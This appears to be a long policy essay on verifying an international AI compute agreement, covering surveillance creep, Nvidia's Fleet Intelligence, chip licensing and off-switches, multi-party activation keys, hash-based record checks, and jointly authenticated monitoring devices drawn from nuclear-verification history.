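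In autumn 2024 the United States disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone carriers. According to the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole call records, listened in on some people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Officials did not say that the hackers got in through the carriers' interception systems, but those systems had gathered the kind of information a foreign intelligence service would want, such as whom the FBI was watching. An earlier case in Greece shows more clearly how interception systems can be misused. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

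The closest precedent for a treaty is UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council set up in 1991 to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its members were supposed to serve the United Nations, but it borrowed many experts and much of its equipment from governments. In 1996 UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons from inspectors, and by 1998 the United States had largely taken over this work. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission.

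American officials defended the interception as a way to help the inspectors. Critics said it had also helped choose targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so the spying was not the only cause of this gap, but it gave Iraq a good argument against letting them back. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should get none in return.

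### A limit that held

Four well-known failures can't show how often creep happens, because systems that stay within their purpose rarely make the news. Germany's motorway toll for lorries has stayed within its purpose despite pressure. Since 2005, roadside cameras have photographed passing vehicles to check which lorries have paid. The system must delete a car's data immediately because cars do not owe the toll. The law also forbids the authorities to use toll data for other purposes, so the data cannot be seized in a criminal investigation.

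Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Toll records might have helped find him, but the federal police couldn't use them. They set up their own number-plate readers instead and caught him in 2013. Later that year the interior ministry suggested giving investigators access to toll data, then dropped the idea after strong opposition.

The prohibition probably survived partly because it left no exception for a judge or minister to widen, and partly because it protected millions of drivers who could vote, unlike the people in Eurodac. Large AI companies could defend themselves against a new use of their data, and so could a rival state able to leave the agreement. Small companies and universities would find this harder, so a monitoring law needs to protect them explicitly. The German police still collected number plates by another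 route, since a limit on one system does not prevent the government from building a second.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The use of one tool that can show where AI chips are has already changed without any treaty. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes the version released in May as a free service for monitoring the operation, health and integrity of large groups of GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Reuters the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

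The change came in two steps. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia said this would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits.

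Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is probably less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has not given a start date or said how locations will be checked during audits.

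Accounts also differ on who receives the data. TecnoAndroid describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Both could be true if Nvidia hosts the service but its staff cannot read customers' records. Customers need a clear answer because a company that can read the records could hand them to a government for another purpose.

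### Creep or ordinary enforcement

People who see this as surveillance creep can point out that customers accepted Fleet Intelligence as a maintenance tool, and that within a year some of them had to use it to satisfy a foreign government's auditors. No legislature voted on the change. Nvidia made it under heavy political pressure, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress. Honest customers also bear part of the burden. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, worries that American measures against smuggling could end up "vilifying an entire region".

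The technology also makes further expansion easy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already transmit temperature and power readings, so adding their location would take little technical change. The group offers this as reassurance that tracking is practical, but a critic could fairly use the same argument to predict that someone will later add the user's identity or the type of work.

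The opposing view is that export enforcement predates Fleet Intelligence, which is only a new way of doing it. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 quotes official guidance that an exporter who goes ahead despite unresolved warning signs may be treated as having known about a violation. The government had also already attached conditions to large sales. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that when the government approved up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". On this view, a buyer who accepted limits on where its chips could go has little reason to complain when the seller checks. Rudometkin himself told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get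 approval.

Both views are partly right, because the customers agreed to different things. The tool's purpose has changed for a company that installed it solely to detect faulty chips, but not for one that buys chips next year knowing that location checks are a condition of sale. This is a mild case so far, because the announced use is narrow and closely related to rules that already existed. It would become serious if officials began using the same readings to learn about customers' business or to monitor work that no export rule restricts.

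The case also weakens the assumption that refusing to prepare for a treaty would prevent the surveillance critics fear. Customers wanted a maintenance tool and Washington wanted to stop smuggling, and that was enough to produce a location system without any plan for a treaty. A government that refuses to prepare may still get tools designed for other purposes, with weaker limits on their use.

### Chips that need permission to run

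Representative Bill Foster wants the law to do more than track chips' location. In 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would also stop chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking, so officials could not use it to disable a diverted chip, as Infobae notes. Foster has told *MIT Technology Review* that he will propose stricter legislation in 2027, which would require each advanced chip to confirm that it had a licence to operate before it could connect.

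This licensing proposal would do more against smuggling than a location check, because a stolen chip might be useless to the thief. But it would also give officials more power. A location check directly lets them learn only where a chip is, whereas whoever issues the licences could stop an owner's work by refusing to renew one, perhaps in an allied country during a trade dispute. A fault in the licensing system or a successful attack on it could also stop many honest users at once.

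One could read Foster's plan as surveillance creep, since he announced the next power before Congress had passed the first. But he has stated his aim publicly and Congress would have to vote on it, so it could also be the right way to expand a system. Whether the plan counts as creep will matter less than its details, particularly the grounds on which officials could refuse a licence, the owner's right to appeal, and what happens to a chip during the appeal.

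### Warning signs

The checklist below draws on these cases. A government can use it before funding a monitoring system, and again whenever someone proposes a new use for that system.

| Warning sign | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operators keep data longer than the check requires | Eurodac held up to ten years of fingerprints when police gained access | When must each record be deleted, and who confirms it? |
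| One body both collects data and enforces rules | The US Treasury obtains SWIFT data and also enforces financial sanctions | Can enforcement staff see raw data without anyone else's approval? |
| The executive can change the purpose alone | Treasury subpoenas for SWIFT data needed neither a judge nor a vote | Which uses does a statute forbid, with no exceptions? |
| Nobody independent audits the system | SWIFT's outside auditor was a major government contractor | Who appoints and pays the auditor, and can it publish its findings? |
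| One party supplies the equipment or staff | American intelligence hid devices in UNSCOM's system | Can the other parties examine everything? |
| The system gathers secrets in one place | Hackers copied information about American surveillance requests | What would an intruder learn? |
| A voluntary tool becomes compulsory | Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies | Can existing users object or leave? |

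Counting the warning signs would be misleading, because some reinforce each other. If one agency holds the data, enforces the rules and can change the data's purpose by order, nobody outside it has to agree before an abuse begins. An independent auditor would find the abuse only after it had begun. Long retention is less dangerous by itself, but it makes every later change of purpose more tempting.

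Fleet Intelligence separates collection from enforcement fairly well, since customers run the tool and the Commerce Department conducts the audits. Control over its purpose is weaker, because Nvidia changed that purpose by announcement. The oversight Nvidia has described is also internal. A committee of its board supervises export compliance, and a new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and the chief executive. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the new post was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

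In a system built to verify a treaty, the most serious combination is probably an executive that can change the system's purpose on its own and equipment that can block computing. A government that finds both should remove one before installation, either by writing the permitted uses into a statute or by leaving out the blocking function. The statute is the weaker remedy because a later legislature can amend it, as happened with Eurodac. Engineers can also make some abuses technically difficult, but they have to know which ones before they settle the design.

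## Designing monitoring that is off by default and discloses little

Engineers have two main ways to make a monitoring system technically difficult to abuse. They can build and test it but leave it dormant by default, unable to collect data or act until agreed conditions hold, which limits who can start monitoring and when. They can also design it for minimal disclosure, so that it reveals only the answer a rule requires.

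### Four ways to be dormant

Monitoring can be kept dormant by installing its hardware but leaving it inactive. Scher and Thiergart describe limits that a later firmware update could impose, such as a block on any training job that runs on more than 16 GPUs. The chips would also need to stop owners from reinstalling the older firmware. Installing the hardware early avoids the long wait for secure chips to spread.

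Operators can also keep records that nobody else may open until an agreement allows it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a design in which a device computes hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre, and inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator stores the data and has to produce a particular piece if inspectors later challenge its hash. This preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear, so if a treaty signed in 2030 required operators to disclose what a data centre had done in 2028, its operator could give an answer that others could check.

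A legislature can pass a law now that lets inspectors into data centres only after a defined event. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect after a set number of ratifications, which anyone could count. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves more to judgement, because owners would have to power off AI hardware whenever the treaty's technical body decided that the available methods could not give enough assurance about how the hardware was used. A domestic law that took effect in "a serious AI emergency" would be even easier to abuse if the government that declared the emergency also carried out the inspections.

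An institution can also train inspectors before it has any right to send them anywhere, as the CTBTO does for on-site inspections.

| Form of dormancy | What it saves | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive hardware | Two to five years for new secure chips | Someone activates it without permission |
| Records kept by the operator | Evidence that nobody could recreate later | Theft, court orders, or records that were false from the start |
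| Legal powers with a trigger | The months or years it takes to pass a law | A government stretches the meaning of the trigger |
| An institution that trains but does not inspect | About a year of recruitment and teaching, on the OPCW's timetable | Funding and skills decline while it waits |

A country that prepares only one of these may save little time. If its chips are ready but its parliament then spends two years deciding who may activate them, the lead time is still at least two years.

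### Three signatures out of five

Keeping monitoring off by default offers little protection if one party can turn it on alone. Monitoring devices could instead start collecting data only when three of five named bodies sign the order. The five could be agencies of the United States, China, Singapore and Switzerland, plus the agreement's secretariat. Each body would have a secret signing key, and every device would store the five matching public keys, which can check a signature but not produce one.

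Engineers could also split a single key between the five bodies. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that encodes the key as a point on a curve. For example, if the key is 7, it could be the value of *y* at *x* = 0 on the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The five bodies would receive the values of *y* at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

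Whoever assembles the key could secretly keep a copy and act alone next time. Separate signatures avoid this. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests them for a related purpose, licensing chips to run.

Requiring more signatures makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of signing when it should not, because someone has bribed, hacked or pressured it. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of failing to sign when it should. If the bodies act independently, these invented figures give the following results.

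| Signatures required | Chance of wrongful activation | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 67% |

Three signatures look like a reasonable compromise here. A fourth would reduce the already small risk of abuse but make deadlock more than four times as likely.

The choice of bodies matters as much as the threshold. If Britain and Japan replaced Singapore and Switzerland and always followed the United States, those three countries could activate the devices on their own. The chance of abuse would then be 5% and the chance of deadlock 20%, the same as if the United States held the only key.

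In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to see this danger and insist on a veto. They warn that without one, the other members could agree on a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. But a veto lets the state least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules can be. In the example, requiring signatures from the United States, China and at least one other body would lower the chance of abuse to about 0.04% but raise the chance of deadlock to 37%.

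A veto does little harm at the start, because a binding limit between the United States and China requires both to consent anyway. It does more harm later if the suspected state can refuse to let inspectors open a disputed record. The parties could therefore require both countries to approve the first activation of monitoring, but let any three of the five bodies approve later requests to open records.

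The activation should also expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that updates to a chip's rules might last three months, and that a majority could extend the current version if the parties failed to agree on a new one. If monitoring worked the same way, collection would stop unless at least three of the five bodies wanted it to continue, and no single state could end it by refusing to sign.

### Observing and disabling

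A secure processor attached to a chip can verify claims without controlling the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats enforcement as an option that designers could add. Adding an off-switch makes misuse much more serious, because someone could then, as well as exposing secrets, stop a country's hospitals, banks or armed forces from using AI.

Petrie's off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits spread through the chip. Each circuit sends out a fresh random number, which an authority signs to create a licence. The licence adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Petrie chose licences that run out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded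 building.

With licences, a deadlock among the five bodies would stop every chip that needs a renewal, whereas a deadlock over activating a monitoring device leaves the device off and the chips working. The 5.8% chance of deadlock in the example would become a 5.8% chance of a mass shutdown. Petrie also warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. His remedies include storing backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop work at once.

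Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue a valid licence, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects honest users, but it also lets each of those states keep its own chips running, whatever it does with them. The switch could therefore help stop thieves and smugglers but would do almost nothing to restrain a major state. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips should always allow some basic computing, such as work on small clusters or on models already approved as safe.

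Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with an off-switch, because each side could respond as soon as it detected a violation by the other. An off-switch would make it less worrying when a state claims to have lost chips, since any it had actually moved to a secret data centre could be refused a licence. Rules built into hardware also prevent a state from abandoning a limit overnight. But a state that secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips could then veto changes to the rules on everyone else's, leaving it the only country free to break the limit.

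Six of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include either a kill switch or a licence that the chip needs to run. In April 2026, however, Ansari described enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical. Large, declared data centres may not need it, since Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. Inspectors could then confirm that the site stayed off.

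American lawmakers have so far mostly chosen monitoring. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which passed 42 to 0, relies on reports to the government and does not require remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

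The Act could still lead to off-switches, because it would have officials assess whether to add mechanisms that slow or disable a chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A government that wants other countries to accept a monitoring device should leave out the disabling circuits, because a promise never to use them is much harder to check than their absence.

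### From a secret record to a yes or no

Suppose an agreement bars any training job from using more than 1,000 chips at once. Operators record every job for each hour it runs, but the records contain commercial secrets. Inspectors could check the rule without reading them:

1. Both sides read the source code of a small checking program and approve it. The program tests only whether a record shows a training job on more than 1,000 chips.
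2. The operator adds a long random number to each record, computes a hash of the two together, and sends the hashes to the inspectors every day.
3. After the hashes arrive, the two sides choose some of the records at random.
4. The operator loads those records into a secure computer that both sides accept. The program confirms that each record matches its hash, and then tests the rule.
5. The computer returns a signed yes or no and erases the records.

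The hash commits the operator to the record without revealing it. A common type of hash is 64 characters long, however large the record, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. An operator that changed a record after sending its hash would therefore fail the check in step 4. The random number keeps inspectors from working out the record by guessing. Without it, if a record contained only the number of chips in a job, from 1 to 100,000, inspectors could hash every number in that range and see which one matched.

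The timing of the random draw also matters. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, assumes that the draw happens after the provider has finished training and committed to its records, so the provider cannot predict which parts others will check. To keep either side from rigging the draw, each can pick a secret number and send the other its hash. They reveal the numbers only after both hashes have arrived, then combine them to select the records.

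Engineers have already built parts of step 4. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which two parties who distrust each other agree on a configuration and lock it. They submit their data only after checking a signed statement that genuine hardware is running that configuration. An AMD processor signs the statement, so China would have to trust an American company or insist on a computer that both sides had examined.

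For step 5, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a signed result that identifies the program and its answer while keeping the input secret. The signature proves which program ran, but the parties still have to make sure the program tests the right thing.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors choose the questions. An inspector who is allowed to ask whether a model has more than 500 billion weights, and then adjust the figure after each answer, can narrow a million possibilities to one with 20 questions. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

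The design must also specify what happens when the program rejects a record. *OVIG*, for example, provides no privacy once a dispute begins, so a mistaken rejection could expose an honest operator's secrets. If the program wrongly rejected one honest record in a thousand, an operator facing 59 checks a month would have about an even chance of at least one false accusation in a year. A second check by a different program, still inside the secure computer, would be sensible before any person read the record.

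### How many records to open

The formula for choosing stretches of training to repeat also works for records. If a fraction *f* of the records break the rule, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 5%, 59 samples give a chance of about 95%, and they work about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand. Rarer violations require many more samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records.

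A serious violation can occupy a small share of the records. If a forbidden job used a tenth of a site's chips for one month, and each record covered the same amount of computing, the job would account for about 0.8% of the year's records. Inspectors who sampled 59 records would have only a 39% chance of catching it, and they would need to sample about 360 for a 95% chance. Monthly checks would help, because the job would make up 10% of the records for the month it ran.

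The formula assumes complete records and a random sample. If the operator never recorded the forbidden job, inspectors won't find it, however many records they open. Hashes don't solve this, since they only prevent changes to existing records. Inspectors also need an independent measure of how much work the chips did.

Kimpson (2026) tested one such measure in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A Rogowski coil, which loops around a cable, recorded the current supplied to a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the recordings of only the permitted activities, idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated between hidden training and declared inference, the monitor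 detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 1,000 sensors would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. The test also treated all training as forbidden. An agreement that allowed some training would need a way to distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones.

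### Hidden weaknesses, stored secrets and untested equipment

Critics say that even an inactive monitoring function gives hackers something to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes this objection to the Chip Security Act, and Petrie accepts that flaws in his own circuits could block legitimate work. Designers can reduce these risks by publishing the design so that outsiders can search it for mistakes. But Aarne and Petrie warn that open-source hardware projects usually have few resources, and a published design attracts careful reviewers only if someone pays them.

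Governments could avoid most of this risk by keeping finished devices in a warehouse until they need them. If the world's AI servers needed 1.9 million devices, and 1,000 teams each installed 20 a day, installation would take 95 working days. That is acceptable with two years of warning but would use up most of a six-month warning.

An owner also needs to know that a dormant device is really off. A software setting is weak evidence, because whoever controls the software can change it. The owner can be more confident about an external sensor, which they can unplug. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* offers a partial solution for network devices, an optical splitter that gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to inspectors. The operator could then see whether a supposedly dormant device was transmitting. Owners still have little assurance about a function built into a chip,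 because they would have to know that the chip contains nothing beyond its published design.

Stored records create a different risk, because thieves could steal them and courts could demand them for cases unrelated to a treaty. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing the company wanted them as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

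Operators can reduce the risk by encrypting the records and splitting the decryption key between bodies in several countries, so that no single court can compel enough of them to unlock the records. They can also delete each record on a fixed date. Inspectors may keep the hashes, which are of no use to a thief once the records and their random numbers are gone. But if records are deleted after two years, inspectors under a future treaty can check only two years of history, and a court can still order the records handed over before they are deleted. A statute that bars other uses of the records would help in the country that passes it but would not protect copies held elsewhere.

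An expiry clause in the law can force legislators to reconsider the whole system, though experience suggests that they often renew it. The American Congress set section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which the government later used to collect phone records in bulk, to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and it finally lapsed in March 2020. Still, the 2015 deadline gave critics enough leverage to end the bulk collection, two years after Edward Snowden made it public. An expiry clause is therefore most useful when the public can find out how officials have used the system.

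Equipment that nobody uses may also fail when inspectors need it for a treaty. If 3% of devices broke down unnoticed each year, about 14% would be useless after five years. Keys get lost, and the staff who know the procedure leave. Regular drills are a good way to reduce these problems. Twice a year, the five bodies could sign a test order that works only on volunteers' servers and expires after two days. Inspectors would look for planted violations, and one body would practise recovering a lost key from its backup.

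A dishonest government could secretly collect real data during a drill, so operators should supply invented records and receive a copy of everything the devices send. Off-switches are much harder to rehearse because few owners would let anyone shut down a working data centre for a test.

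## Making a mechanism acceptable to a rival state

Drills and shared signing keys are useful only if a rival agrees to install the device, and the two governments need different assurances first. The inspecting side must believe that the device reports accurately, even though it will spend years in a building the other side controls. Nuclear specialists call the work of providing this assurance "authentication". The inspected side must believe that the device leaks nothing beyond the agreed answer and cannot disable any chips, and the work of providing that assurance is called "certification".

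Chinese officials may suspect that an American-made power meter in a Chinese data centre contains a hidden transmitter, while American inspectors may suspect that a Chinese-made one under-reports the load. A device that one side designs alone therefore satisfies at most one side. The American meter might satisfy neither, because American inspectors would also have to rule out tampering after delivery.

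Such suspicion is reasonable, because security hardware often fails even when its makers want it to work. Baker and colleagues cite the case of a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security features. A state could disguise a deliberate weakness as one of these mistakes.

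### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its performance to meet the American export rules of the time. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales of the chip, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report in which the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier, so the regulator could point to American plans for tracking chips as a reason to suspect that Nvidia's chips already had tracking built in.

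Nvidia denied this within days. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published its statement in both English and Chinese. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hidden controls would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The company accepts monitoring software that customers choose to run, but not controls built into the hardware.

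Nvidia's denial included no evidence that Chinese customers could check. The company also had commercial reasons to issue it, since it wanted to keep selling in China and to discourage Congress from requiring such controls. The distinction it drew between optional software and built-in controls became less reassuring in November 2026, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

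The Chinese government then began steering companies away from Nvidia chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

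Fear of back doors is only one explanation for these decisions. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and pressure on Nvidia was useful in trade talks with Washington. The rule for state-funded data centres covered all foreign AI chips, whatever their security features, which fits industrial policy at least as well as a specific fear of back doors in the H20. Smugglers found plenty of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips, so many companies were evidently less worried than the regulator.

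The dispute therefore shows how easily a government can use the fear of back doors to justify refusing a device, but not how much that fear influenced China's decisions. Making the device open to inspection would help whether or not the fear is genuine. Inspection may remove a genuine fear, and if officials still refuse after a thorough inspection, negotiators will know they have to deal with some other objection.

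The United States would be just as suspicious of Chinese equipment. American regulators stopped authorising new Huawei telecoms equipment in 2022 on national security grounds.

If China's state-funded data centres buy only Chinese chips, verification features built into American chips will not cover many of the sites that American inspectors would most want to check. An external device that works with any maker's chips avoids this problem.

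### What nuclear scientists tried

American and Soviet scientists faced the same double problem when they tried to monitor nuclear tests inside each other's countries. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. American university seismologists supplied the instruments and had the first station in Kazakhstan working by July. Soviet scientists worked beside them and shared the recordings, so they could see what the equipment did, and a seismometer reveals little about a bomb's design.

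However, when the Soviet government resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the tests. The stations never became an official means of verification, but they showed that the Soviet Union would allow foreign equipment near a secret site. They also helped lead to a permanent joint network.

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment was an official project that used more intrusive equipment. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada in August, the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan in September, and each measured the yield of the other's bomb with its own instruments at the test site. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Soviet officials had reason to worry,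 because a cable that close might pick up signals that revealed the bomb's design.

The two governments adopted the method in a 1990 protocol to their treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The protocol required the visitors to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could examine the other, so a spying device hidden in one set had an even chance of ending up in the host's laboratory. The Soviet Union carried out its last test before the protocol took effect in December 1990, so American inspectors never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

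In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA looked for a way to confirm that containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the plutonium's secret properties. Their solution was an information barrier, a shielded system that makes a detailed measurement but displays only a pass or fail light. It would test, for instance, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

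A Russian weapons laboratory built a prototype under contract to American laboratories. In its open mode, inspectors could see the full measurement of a harmless sample and check that the lights reported it correctly. In its secure mode, used for secret items, they saw only the lights. The laboratory demonstrated the system in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. The three parties had also drafted a model agreement, but neither country signed one.

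Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping it to acquire them, so their information barrier had to keep British design secrets from the Norwegians. Scientists from both countries designed it together from simple electronics, because they thought neither side would trust a finished device from the other. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the weapon. No treaty has adopted their barrier, but Sweden and the United States later joined the two countries in a wider partnership, which held an exercise at a British air base in 2017.

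Of the four cases, only the Joint Verification Experiment led to a procedure in a binding treaty, and the two governments had already signed that treaty and wanted to ratify it. The information barriers addressed distrust more completely, but no government needed them urgently enough to put them in a treaty. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that good joint engineering makes a deal possible without making governments want one.

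### Building a device that both sides can check

Engineers can apply much of this experience to a power meter or network tap for AI. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. A full procedure might run as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries agree what the device will measure, how much data it may send, and which functions it must not have.
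2. They publish the circuit diagrams and software, and each side pays its own experts to look for weaknesses.
3. Factories in both countries make the devices, with staff from the other country watching. Alternatively, both sides supervise a single factory.
4. Each side picks finished devices at random and takes them apart to compare them with the design.
5. Both sides test the remaining devices on harmless work, such as training a small public model, where everyone can see the right answer.
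6. They install the devices under seals from both countries, and from time to time remove a few for examination.

Both sides have to guard the devices at all times, because the last side to be alone with a device could alter it. They should therefore keep finished devices in a store that neither side can enter without the other.

Random selection works best when there are plenty of spares. Suppose a site needs one device and the maker delivers ten. The other side installs one at random and destroys the other nine to examine them. If the examination always reveals an alteration, a single altered device has a 10% chance of being installed and a 90% chance of being found, and altering all ten would guarantee discovery.

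Destroying nine devices for every one installed would be wasteful when an agreement needs many of them. If it needs 1,000, the maker could deliver 1,100 and the other side could destroy 100. A maker that altered ten devices would escape detection about 38% of the time, and one that altered 30 about 5.5% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much each device monitors. If each monitors a server with eight chips, 30 altered devices hide only 240 chips. If each monitors a whole data centre, a single altered device could hide a forbidden training run, so inspectors need many more spares for each device in use.

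Destroying samples won't reveal a weakness in the agreed design, since every device will match that design. Only the experts in step 2 can find such a weakness, and they are more likely to find it if the design is simple. Baker and colleagues point out that some software for isolating programs from one another has tens of thousands of lines of code, while the Linux operating system has millions.

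The same reasoning favours old chips. The 6502, a processor from 1975, has about 3,500 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the 6502's entire circuit from photographs. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a 6502-based information barrier for nuclear weapons. They argued that nobody making such chips decades ago would have planted a back door for a use that did not yet exist.

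Chips that old are too slow for some of the work. A 6502 typically runs at about a million cycles per second, which is fast enough to read a power meter. But a device on a single fast data-centre link has to handle millions of packets per second, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The parties would need a newer chip for that, perhaps one made in the jointly supervised older factories that Harack and colleagues suggest.

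*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Each side relies on its own components, and an optical splitter lets the operator see what the inspectors receive. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Both sides would still have to monitor the building, because an unrecorded cable would bypass the device. The design aims to keep the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but it doesn't directly stop the work itself.

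External devices, such as meters, would also be much cheaper to replace if they could no longer be trusted. If someone finds a flaw in a security circuit inside an AI chip, the owner may have to replace the whole chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that parties who can't agree on any monitoring device could still disconnect their AI chips under inspection, but everyone would then lose the income and services those chips provide. A trusted device is worth paying for partly because it lets permitted work continue.

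### A data centre that both sides trust

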